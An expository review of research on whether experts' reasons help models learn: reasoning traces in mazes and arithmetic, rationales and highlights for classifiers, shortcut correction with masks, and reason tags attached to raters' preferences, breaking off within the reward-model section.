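All these results assume that the process that wrote the trace also produced the verdict. In the work of Hanneke and colleagues, the verdict is the last symbol of the trace. Altabaa and colleagues pair each candidate way of reaching verdicts with its own way of writing traces. A mismatch in the trace counts against a rule's verdicts only because of this link between trace and verdict.

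Suppose that B decides by the rib shadow and afterwards composes a reason from phrases learned in training. B's verdicts then come from one rule, $f$, and the reasons from another, $g$. Since any $f$ could go with any $g$, the learner has to consider candidates that pair B's $g$ with a slightly different $f$. Such a candidate gives the same reason as B on every film, so the learner can rule it out only by its verdicts, which may differ from B's on barely 1% of films. The information drops from 0.69 to 0.01, and the number of cases needed rises from 15 to 988, even if B's reasons are fluent, detailed and perfectly consistent. Altabaa and colleagues give this arrangement as their example of an uninformative trace.

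Mixed records fall in between. If B gives a true trace on one film in ten and the same stock phrase on the rest, the traces will expose a wrong rule on about 5% of films, assuming a true trace exposes it half the time. The learner would then need 194 cases, still a fifth as many as with labels alone.

Traces can even do harm when the learner's candidate rules cannot reproduce them. Suppose one of the 1,024 rules matches all of B's verdicts, but none of the rules ever produces B's reasons. Every rule then has a trace error of 100%, and a learner that minimises trace error has no basis for choosing among them. It would have done better to learn from the labels alone. Pooling traces from several experts could cause a similar problem if they reach the same verdicts through different reasoning.

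A reason composed after a judgement may still teach a learner something true. Suppose A recognises nodules at a glance and then gives a textbook account of why they are dangerous. The account would convey what A can say about nodules, but there would be no particular reason to expect the learner to acquire A's policy for finding them.

Whether people's reasons come from the process that produced their verdicts is a question for psychology. Machine learning experiments can separately test whether a model uses the content of a trace, even when the trace certainly came from the process that produced the verdict.

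### Mazes with another maze's trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The expert was A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Its trace lists each cell when the algorithm adds it to the queue and again when it finishes with it, along with the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left. The same search produces both the trace and the path.

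The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes under three conditions. Some models saw only the correct path, and others saw the correct trace and then the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze came with its own correct path but the trace of an unrelated maze. At test time, the models in both trace conditions wrote a trace before giving a path. The researchers later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a larger model that already had general training, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English.

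| Model and training mazes | Training traces | Loop-free mazes | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Small, loop-free | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small, loop-free | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Small, scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Small, scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
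| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

*Percentage of test mazes solved, from Valmeekam and colleagues.*

Small models trained on traces swapped in from other mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and sometimes much better. Both did far better than models trained without traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. In the scattered-wall mazes, swapped traces kept their advantage when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start and when they shuffled the traces in a different order.

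The small models gained from having a trace, but there is no sign that the gain came from the trace's description of the maze they were solving. Without the third row, the jump from 10% to 80% would have looked like proof that the model had learned to search from A\*'s traces.

Models trained on swapped traces could have benefited in at least two other ways. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a long trace gives it many more passes through the network before it outputs a path. A swapped trace is also still a real search of a maze, so it shows what searching looks like in general. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

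Unlike the other results, those for Qwen3-8B suggest that the model used the content of the traces, although Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the rest. Swapped traces did slightly or clearly worse than no trace on most types of maze. Correct traces raised accuracy on mazes with long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%, and swapped traces did not produce the same gain. However, these results come from a single set of runs, and the researchers note that Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included mazes.

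This is consistent with the calculation of 15 cases against 988, which applies to a learner that discards every rule whose trace conflicts with the expert's. A neural network that learns to predict the trace and then the path need not do this, and can learn to imitate the trace and the path separately.

### Arithmetic that needs many steps

The findings differ for problems that need a long chain of calculation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school-maths problems, such as working out how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have from scattered facts about marshes, manatees and organs. Each sentence in a trace defines one quantity and computes it from earlier ones. A program can check every sentence against the problem.

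The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides swapping traces between problems, they shuffled the words and numbers in the opening sentences of some traces and left the rest unchanged.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
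| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

*Percentage of correct answers, from Puduppully and colleagues. Always answering zero would score about 15%.*

Unlike the maze result, this one shows a disadvantage for swapped traces, which scored 81.7% overall against 87.6% for the model without any trace. Even the 81.7% is high only because most of the problems were short. Models with swapped traces solved nearly all problems of up to four operations but only about 30% of those with eleven. Beyond the training range, they did little better than a model that always answers zero, while the model with correct traces still solved 58% of the hardest problems.

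Swapping traces preserves their form but removes their connection to the problem, while scrambling a few opening sentences mostly damages form and leaves the right names and numbers in place. On problems of 15 operations, the model whose traces had 30% of their sentences scrambled scored 74.9%, and the model with swapped traces scored 19.9%. Much of that difference must come from the later sentences, which were still correct and readable. Order also matters, because fully scrambled traces contained all the right numbers but led to much lower scores than no traces.

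Puduppully and colleagues suggest why mazes and arithmetic gave such different results. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas the longer arithmetic problems required more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of sequential calculations in one pass, after which it has to write down intermediate results and use them. If that is right, the content of an expert's trace should help a model most when her judgement takes many dependent steps, as in calculating a drug dose or tracing liability through a contract. It may help less when she reaches a verdict at a glance.

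The experiment also gives a reason not to judge a learner by its answers alone. The model trained only on correct traces still produced invalid traces for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems of 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems of 23 operations. Sometimes it used the wrong quantity, which happened to have the right value, and sometimes a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. In about half of the invalid traces on the hardest problems, a reader could have found a flaw only by going back to the problem.

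A trace that looks expert also does not show that the model has an expert's skill. The correct training traces computed only the quantities that the question required, and so did 99.9% of the model's own traces on 15-operation problems. An earlier research group had interpreted this as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces kept to the required quantities. A model trained on A's notes could likewise copy A's terse style without learning how A decides what to leave out.

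### Traces that people wrote

Unlike experts, A\* and the arithmetic program write traces in a rigid format. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained language models on human-written solutions to maths and programming problems, then compared these with solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They split the larger model's solutions by whether they ended in a correct answer.

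On a set of competition maths problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on the human solutions, 19% after training on machine solutions with wrong answers, and 23% after training on machine solutions with correct answers. On school maths, the scores were 29%, 40% and 38% respectively. The model therefore did better after training on wrong machine solutions than on correct human ones. All of these scores are inflated, because Chandra and colleagues report the best score each model reached on the test problems at any point in training.

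Their explanation is that machine-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the learner would write itself. To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions and told it to add nothing. Training on the paraphrases raised the score on competition maths from 17% to 20% for the small model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The paraphrases may still have added clarity or spelled out skipped steps, so familiarity might not account for the whole gain. But the result suggests that when a model learns little from an expert's reasons, the reasons may still be useful and only their wording may be unsuited to that model.

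Content mattered here too. The "wrong" solutions were often mostly right, with a slip in the arithmetic near the end. When Chandra and colleagues asked for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these into the correct machine solutions, accuracy fell steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
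| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

At the bottom of the table, the model scored below the 12% it had managed before any of this training. There was similar evidence from a countdown game, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on solutions with correct answers, but only 16% after training on those with wrong answers.

These comparisons vary the quality of the reasoning, but they include no condition that pairs each problem with the solution to a different problem, and no condition with answers alone. So they cannot show how much of the 17% from human solutions came from what people wrote about each problem.

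Other studies alter a trace that a model reads while answering, without any training. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed all the prose from reasoning chains and put the lines in arbitrary order, and a model still reached 83% accuracy. The model did need the numbers and the explicit answer, which suggests that it was partly reading the answer from the trace. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports the view that the content of a trace matters more than its length. Puduppully and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wang and others in which worked examples with incorrect steps kept most of their benefit, provided the steps were relevant to the problem and in a sensible order. These studies test how models use a trace they are given while answering, and a model could do that well yet learn little from training on thousands of traces.

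### The control that a claim of transmission needs

A developer needs more than a gain over labels to claim that an expert's traces passed on her judgement. The developer should also put the same model through the same training with mismatched traces, so that each case keeps its own label but carries another case's trace. A fuller design would have four conditions, each adding something to the one before.

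| Training condition | What the learner gets besides the label |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Nothing |
| Labels with meaningless filler | Room for extra computation |
| Labels with traces from other cases | The above, plus the expert's vocabulary and general habits |
| Labels with their own traces | The above, plus what she noted about this case |

Only the difference between the last two rows measures whether the learner used what the expert noted about particular cases. Swapping traces between cases keeps the expert's style and average length, so only the match with the case changes. Rewriting or corrupting the traces also makes them less familiar to the model. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports that none of 335 traces rewritten at greater length began with a word the model would have produced when answering in its own way.

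Filler needs its own row because it can help on some tasks. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pfau and others in which repeated meaningless tokens helped nearly as much as real reasoning on an artificial task whose parts a model could process in parallel. The tokens did not replace reasoning that had to proceed step by step.

Swapping experts' traces takes more care than swapping A\*'s. A radiologist's notes often reveal her verdict, so a random swap could attach "heart border clear, nothing to report" to a film labelled "refer". If accuracy then fell, the contradiction might be the cause. The developer can avoid this by swapping traces only among films with the same verdict, and it makes sense to match them for length too. Puduppully and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which each swapped trace had the right number of operations, and their result barely changed.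 The swap should also cover every case, because partial swapping hurt accuracy in the mazes for reasons that may have had little to do with content.

The choice of test cases can determine whether a difference between correct and swapped traces is visible. On short arithmetic problems the two looked equally good, and a difference appeared only as the problems grew longer. A developer should therefore include test cases that are harder than the training cases or come from another source. The developer should also train each model several times, because in the arithmetic study two training runs with identical correct traces differed by more than ten points on the hardest problems.

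Swapping an expert's traces between films also preserves whatever the traces have in common, and some of that may be what a learner needs. If A checks the space behind the heart on every film, a trace from any film will mention it. A model could learn this habit equally well from matched and mismatched traces, so comparing the two would not reveal it. To detect it, the developer would have to compare mismatched traces with filler, or with the traces of a radiologist who lacks the habit.

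Even if matched traces clearly did better, the premise of Altabaa and colleagues would remain untested. Suppose A picks out the nodule by a process that A cannot describe, then writes "rounded spot behind the heart" as a justification. That phrase describes A's film better than it describes other films, so a model could learn more from it when it is paired with that film, even though it played no part in A's verdict.

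## Training classifiers on written reasons and highlighted evidence

Most experiments on rationales use *classifiers*, models that sort cases into a fixed set of classes. A cancer registry, for instance, has to file each pathology report under the organ where the cancer began. Take this made-up report:

> Liver biopsy: metastatic adenocarcinoma, consistent with colonic origin. History of breast cancer.

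The right label is "colon". An expert could highlight the words "consistent with colonic origin" or write a reason, such as "The tumour is in the liver but started in the colon." A model trained on the label alone could associate "colon" with any word in the report, including "liver".

### Input, target or prior

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts methods of training on reasons by the role the reason plays.

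When the reason is an *input*, the model reads it alongside the report to make its prediction. But nobody has written a reason for a new report, and the expert's reason in the example names the colon, so the model could read the label from it. Hase and Bansal avoid both problems by having the model find and read the most relevant reasons from other training cases. For the liver biopsy, a useful reason would be an earlier note that a metastatic tumour began somewhere other than where the surgeon found it.

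A developer can also put an expert's general rules in a large language model's prompt. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports an experiment that removed detailed labelling rules from the prompts of several models. Without the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash did noticeably worse on five of nine labels, but three models did slightly better on the label "serious".

When the reason is a *target*, the model learns to produce it, either by outputting the label "colon" and then the expert's sentence or by marking the words she highlighted. Researchers hope this training also improves the model's labels, but none of the studies of written targets that Hase and Bansal reviewed had found such an improvement.

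As a *prior*, the reason makes some rules easier for the model to learn than others. A common version constrains *attention*, the weights that a language model gives to different words as it combines them. Training then minimises

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{label penalty} + \lambda \times \text{mismatch between attention and highlight}$$

where λ sets how much the highlight counts. The example highlight has four words, so the target is a weight of 0.25 on each of them and zero elsewhere. A model that puts most of its weight on "liver" pays a penalty even if it answers "colon".

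In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators highlight the passages in film reviews that justified a positive or negative label. They then removed those passages from copies of the reviews and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the originals. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers explained the labels on more than half a million pairs of sentences. Each label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a baby who wants to play with a guitar, and the second mentions "a blonde baby". The label is "neutral", and the reason given is "Not all babies are blonde."

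### Gains on a puzzle but not on real text

Hase and Bansal tested reasons as inputs on a puzzle they designed. Each case is a list of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on which of two particular numbers appears more often. The first entry, the index, determines four candidate numbers. Index 962, for example, stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second entry is 1, the model must compare the counts of 80 and 40, and if it is 2, the counts of 17 and 27. The reason given with each case lists the four numbers for its index.

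On this puzzle, a model trained on 5,000 labelled cases scored about 62%, and one trained on 50,000 scored 87%. A model that was trained on 5,000 explained cases and could look up reasons from the training set scored above 98%, higher than the model trained on ten times as many cases without explanations.

The same method produced no significant gain on e-SNLI or on SemEval and TACRED, two datasets about how the people or things in a sentence are related. With 5,000 cases from e-SNLI, accuracy was 84.8% without reasons and 85.0% with them. But increasing the number of TACRED cases with plain labels from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

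Hase and Bansal list six conditions that their method seems to need and suggest that the real datasets fail at least one, though they do not establish which. The reason must make it easier to work out something that is hard to get from the case alone, and it must also apply to other cases. The model must be able to interpret the reason, and both the classifier and the search component must work reasonably well before they can train together. The model must also have an easy way to find the reason. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the puzzle, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

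"Not all babies are blonde" probably fails the first two conditions, because a language model is likely to know it already and it helps with few other pairs. A reason in the puzzle supplies a fact that the model would otherwise have to infer from many labels, as would an expert's explanation of a hospital's private abbreviation. The results on SemEval and TACRED are weaker evidence against reasons, because those datasets had only 203 and 169 reasons.

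### Highlights against more pathology reports

None of this work compares highlights with the labels that raters could have produced with the same effort. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison of this kind, using 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Registry staff had labelled each report with one of 69 sites where a cancer can begin.

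The highlights came from routine quality control. A program coded reports, and specialists reviewed about a tenth of its output. When a specialist disagreed with the program's first choice, they entered the right site and highlighted the words that supported it. This produced 99,125 usable highlights, averaging 14 words in reports of almost 600.

Metzner and colleagues kept 2,446 highlights for testing and trained on the other 96,679. Each highlight became its own short training example, so "consistent with colonic origin" would appear as a complete text labelled "colon". In early trials, this had worked better than using the highlights as targets or to guide attention. As a control, the researchers replaced the highlights with 96,679 additional labelled reports with the same mix of cancer sites.

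They trained Clinical Longformer, a language model already trained on medical text, and a version of it with an added component for weighing whole phrases. Accuracy is the share of test reports that a model sorted correctly. *Macro-F1* is the average of 69 scores, one for each cancer site, that reflect both missed cases and false alarms. Each site has equal weight, so rare cancers count as much as breast cancer, which accounted for 29% of the training reports.

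| Added to 87,252 labelled reports | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: macro-F1 | Phrase model: accuracy | Phrase model: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 highlights (loose filter) | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| 80,950 highlights (strict filter) | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
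| 96,679 more labelled reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

*Results on 22,012 test reports, from Metzner and colleagues. The filters removed highlights that did not lead a model to the same prediction as the full report.*

Adding reports helped more than adding highlights on every measure. The difference was large for the standard model, whose accuracy rose by 0.3 points with the full set of highlights and by 1.8 points with the additional reports. It was much smaller for the phrase model, where the confidence intervals for highlights and reports overlap on both measures. Highlights raised that model's macro-F1 by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for reports, so they may have helped somewhat with rare cancers.

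Metzner and colleagues also tried adding only 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancers, and overall performance generally fell. For kidney cancer, the standard model's F1 score was 0.52 without highlights, 0.55 with 500 and 0.43 with 1,000.

Another of their experiments may explain why the highlights added so little. When they deleted the highlighted words from the training reports, the phrase model's accuracy stayed at 90.0%, and its macro-F1 fell only from 0.597 to 0.579. Training on the highlights alone gave an accuracy of 78.0%. The rest of the report evidently contained enough to predict the site without the words that specialists considered decisive. The model may have relied on legitimate evidence, such as a second mention of the organ, or on an accidental pattern in how hospitals write reports, but this experiment doesn't show which.

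### The price of a highlight

Metzner and colleagues advise developers to label more reports if they want accuracy. But they did not measure how long either task took, so their comparison matches the number of added examples but not the time spent on them.

The results give a rough upper limit on what a highlight is worth. If extra data brings diminishing returns, as it usually does, a developer could have matched the highlights' 2.0-point gain in the phrase model's macro-F1 with at most 71% of the extra reports that raised it by 2.8 points. Highlights would then be the better buy only if each cost less than 71% as much as a newly labelled report. The same calculation gives a limit of one half for the phrase model's accuracy and about one sixth for the standard model's.

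In *ER-Test*, highlighting an already labelled film review took 0.78 times as long as labelling a new one. If highlighting always took that long, the time would be better spent on new labels by every measure. The ratio could be much lower for a specialist who has just read a long pathology report to correct its label, because marking a dozen words might take only a few more seconds. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting the label and the highlight together is the most efficient use of annotators' time. *ER-Test* doesn't support this, since doing both at once took slightly longer than doing them separately, but its reviews were short, so there was little reading time to save.

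The choice of reports may also have favoured the control. Specialists made highlights only where they disagreed with the program, and 83% of the highlighted training reports came from New Jersey, compared with 49% of the test reports. The additional reports seem to have come from the same general pool as the test reports, so they may have resembled the test reports more closely than the highlighted reports did. The study had no control with mismatched highlights, so it does not show how much of the small gain came from what the experts marked.

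### Long reasons can drown out the label

Some of the disappointing results may come from how developers mix reasons with labels. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining the two on 34 Chinese datasets, with tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its author's stance. These tasks depend more on finding the key part of a text than on a long chain of reasoning.

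Training normally averages a language model's penalty over all the tokens it has to predict. If a label takes up 2 tokens and the reason 98, the label accounts for only 2% of the average, so training does little to improve the model's labels. Shi and colleagues therefore averaged the penalties for the label and the reason separately, then added the two averages, a method they call Align.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
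|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then reason | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and reason as separate examples, averaged together | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Label and reason averaged separately (Align) | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

*Average scores on five types of task, from Shi and colleagues. Models gave the label directly, except in the second row, where they wrote a reason first.*

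Align was the only method that consistently beat labels alone. Its advantage was 3.6 points for the smallest model but less than half a point for the two larger ones. The pattern was similar on kinds of task missing from the training data. The smallest model's score on reading comprehension rose from 28.2 with labels to 39.4 with Align, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 80.8 to 81.4.

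A commercial language model, Hunyuan-turbo, wrote the reasons, not experts. It had already seen the correct label, so the reasons are justifications of a known answer. They still helped, which suggests that a reason can be useful for training even if it played no part in the original judgement. But because no expert wrote them, the gain is little evidence that the model learned how an expert judges. Some of the gain may come from knowledge passed from a larger model to a smaller one.

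### Attention that matches the highlight

Constraining attention has also had mixed results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tried it in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* with four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version, but only about 10 of those improvements were consistent when the researchers resampled their three training runs.

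The largest gain came in recognising arguments in text. Highlights raised the F1 score of BERT, an older language model, by 1% when the test topics also appeared in training and by 14% when they were new. The other three models gained little or nothing on this task. Still, BERT's result fits the idea that highlights help most on unfamiliar cases, which *ER-Test* also found when it moved from short film reviews to longer ones.

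Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether such a model does better because it relies on the words people highlighted. They used film reviews like those in *ER-Test* and 15 training runs per method. The attention constraint raised the F1 score on longer reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, largely by making very poor runs less common.

The constraint applied to attention in the model's top layer, where a measure of how well attention picked out the highlighted words rose from 36 to 79 out of 100. Ferreira and colleagues then used other methods to estimate which words affected the prediction, and their scores barely changed, with one going from 58.5 to 58.4. The model could satisfy the constraint in its top layer while lower layers kept using the same words as before.

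They also enforced the match more strictly, using a measure that follows attention through every layer. This made the model rely more on the highlighted words, but its F1 score on the longer reviews fell to 89.6, below the model without highlights. So the original improvement probably did not come from relying on the words that people had marked. A developer who checks only whether a model's attention resembles an expert's highlights could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned her judgement.

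### Shortcuts and how reasons can correct them

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not reliably connected to it. For example, a model might detect rib shadows instead of lung nodules in chest X-rays. More labels from similar X-rays would not correct it, because rib shadows would predict those labels too. A highlight around the nodule adds the missing information by showing which part of the image the label is based on.

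Tao and Shokri (2025) show in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that such information can change the rule a model learns. They used drawings of foxes and cats that differ only in whether their heads are triangular or round, drawings of triangles pointing up or down, and photographs of two bird species that look alike except for beak size. For each picture, a mask marked the part that determines the correct label, such as the beak.

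Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the model learns from labels as usual. In the second, it processes the picture twice, once whole and once with everything outside the mask removed. A small added layer learns to filter out whatever lies outside the mask by making the model's internal representation of the whole picture resemble that of the masked one. The second stage adjusts only this layer, so it doesn't interfere with what the rest of the network learns from the labels.

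Tao and Shokri checked which rule the models had learned by testing them on new pictures that follow the same rule. They removed the bodies from the foxes and cats, leaving only triangles and circles, and cut the triangles down to pentagons that still pointed up or down.

| Training pictures | Number | New test | Labels only | Penalty method | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats | 50 | Heads alone | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
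| Foxes and cats | 1,000 | Heads alone | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |
| Triangles | 10 | Pentagons | 56.1 | 56.5 | 71.0 |
| Triangles | 100 | Pentagons | 67.3 | 60.5 | 85.5 |

*Average accuracy of 30 models (%), from Tao and Shokri. The penalty method adds a term to the label penalty to discourage reliance on pixels outside the mask.*

The masks also made separately trained models more alike. Models trained on the same 50 pictures of foxes and cats agreed on 56% of test pictures when trained with labels alone, little more than chance, and on 93% when trained with masks. When Tao and Shokri added a shortcut to the training pictures, such as a small square in the left corner for foxes and the right corner for cats, the models trained with masks were the most accurate on pictures without the shortcut.

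These conditions were favourable because the networks were small and had no earlier training, and every mask was correct and contained the deciding feature. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran a broader test with pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. They planted three kinds of shortcut (a coloured patch, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture), then measured accuracy after breaking the link between shortcut and label.

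Training on additional copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Penalising the model for relying on pixels outside the clothing raised it by at most 1.6 points, although it made the model's apparent focus match the clothing much better. Both figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used the same test to choose the best setting for each method. Masks worked best against the patch and the background, which they can remove, and less well against the tint, which also covered the clothing. Without a planted shortcut, none of the methods made a noticeable difference.

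Naming the relevant feature in a written reason may not be enough to make a model rely on it. Hase and Bansal made a version of their puzzle in which the relevant and irrelevant pairs of numbers always gave the same answer during training, and supplied reasons that named only the relevant pair. On test cases where the two pairs could disagree, accuracy was only about 75%, which a model can reach by mixing the two. Either pair gave the right answer throughout training, so the model could fit the training data without learning what the reasons meant. A mask avoids this problem by removing the shortcut from the picture.

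### When reasons are worth collecting

Reasons are most likely to help when several rules fit the available labels and the reasons exclude the wrong ones. Several rules often fit when cases are few or share a shortcut, and the benefit appears on test cases where those rules give different answers. Reasons add much less when there are tens of thousands of varied labels and the test cases are familiar, as in the pathology study. A reason can also help by supplying a fact the model lacks, as in the number puzzle.

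Cost still matters in the favourable cases. Tao and Shokri estimate that their method needs between a third and a tenth as many pictures as training on labels alone to reach the same accuracy. At the crowd-work prices they quote, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box round part of a picture costs 3.6 cents. A picture with both costs as much as four labels, so the method saves money only if it cuts the number of pictures to less than a quarter. For a rare disease, the price of another label may be irrelevant because there are no more patients to provide pictures.

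A developer can also ask for reasons only where they are likely to change what the model learns. Younesian (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, proposes starting with a few explained cases, then using a fixed budget to get explanations for the cases where the model's own explanation is most uncertain. The specialists in the pathology study similarly highlighted text only in the reports that the program had got wrong, but the benefit was small.

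Experts may also disagree about the evidence when they agree on the verdict. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, describe a set of Portuguese comments that two experts labelled as offensive or not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.75 on the labels but 0.62 on the words they highlighted. A developer then has to decide whose highlights to use. In a similar English dataset, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results by keeping every word that any annotator marked than by keeping only the words they all marked. Pooling may recover evidence that one expert left out, but it also keeps mistakes. If B outlines the rib shadow, training a model to follow the outline will teach it B's mistake more effectively than B's labels would.

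## Reasons attached to raters' preferences

A rater who prefers one chatbot reply to another can also give a reason, by ticking a box or by writing a sentence or a full critique. Legal theorists have worked out precisely what a reason adds to a decision, because courts need to know how far an earlier ruling binds them.

### What a stated reason settles

Under the *result model* of precedent, an earlier ruling settles only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. Morello and Ciabattoni count one case as at least as strong for a defendant as another if it has at least the same factors in the defendant's favour and no extra ones in the plaintiff's.

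In *A factor based definition of precedential constraint*, the philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon develop the *reason model*, under which the court's stated reason matters too. Later courts must decide consistently with how the earlier court weighed the reasons. If a court names one factor as its reason, it has judged that this factor outweighs everything on the losing side.

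Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's reply to a medical question and marks it "good". The reply answers the question, admits uncertainty and cites a source, but it is long-winded. A future reply may have or lack each of these four features, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

| What the rater records | Combinations this settles as "good" |
|---|---|
| "Good" | 2 |
| "Good, because it answers the question, admits uncertainty and cites a source" | 2 |
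| "Good, because it answers the question and admits uncertainty" | 4 |
| "Good, because it admits uncertainty" | 8 |

From the verdict alone, we can conclude only that replies with all three good points are good, whether or not they are long-winded. If the rater's reason is that the reply admits uncertainty, that point alone was enough to outweigh the long-windedness, so every reply that admits uncertainty should be good, whatever its other three features. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of those features. A reason that lists all three good points adds nothing to the verdict.

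Neither model covers a reply with a new fault, such as a factual error, because the rater has not yet weighed that fault against anything. The advantage of a reason also depends on points being simply present or absent. When points come in degrees, the original reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. For example, if the reply ran to 300 words and cited one source, the rater has shown only that admitting uncertainty was enough at that length and with that much sourcing, which does not settle the verdict on a reply that is worse in even one respect.

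A more serious objection is that the rater may not agree with the generalisation. One of the eight combinations is a reply that admits uncertainty at great length, cites nothing and never answers the question. Few raters would call it good. The rater probably mentioned uncertainty because it stood out, and took it for granted that a good reply answers the question.

Unlike a judge, who writes an opinion knowing that later courts will apply it, a rater filling in a comment box has made no commitment about other cases. Even in law, it is debatable how far a decision applies beyond its own case. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond treats a precedent as a decision about the reasons in one case, not as a general rule. Lamond notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* that it is unclear why the similarity of two situations is a reason to treat them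 alike.

A developer can check the generalisation with one more label, by asking the rater to judge a long-winded reply that admits uncertainty but has neither of the other good points. If the rater calls it good, then even without a stated reason, that verdict settles the same eight combinations under the result model. If the rater rejects it, the stated reason was incomplete. Such checks matter because people can justify even choices they did not make. They also suggest a low-effort use for reasons, which is helping a developer choose the next case to show the rater.

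### Reason tags in a reward model

An ordinary reward model is trained without using raters' reasons. Its only penalty is −ln *P*, where *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen output beats the rejected one. The penalty is 0.69 when the two outputs have equal scores and 0.31 when the chosen output scores one point higher.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a second task. Their raters watched pairs of clips in which a simulated off-road robot drove to the same goal past the same obstacles. For each pair, the rater chose a clip and ticked reasons from a menu that included "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The reward model had to predict both the choice and the ticks:

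$$\text{penalty} = -\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) \;-\; 0.2\sum_k \big[c_k \ln p_k + (1-c_k)\ln(1-p_k)\big] \;+\; 0.001 \times \text{regulariser}$$

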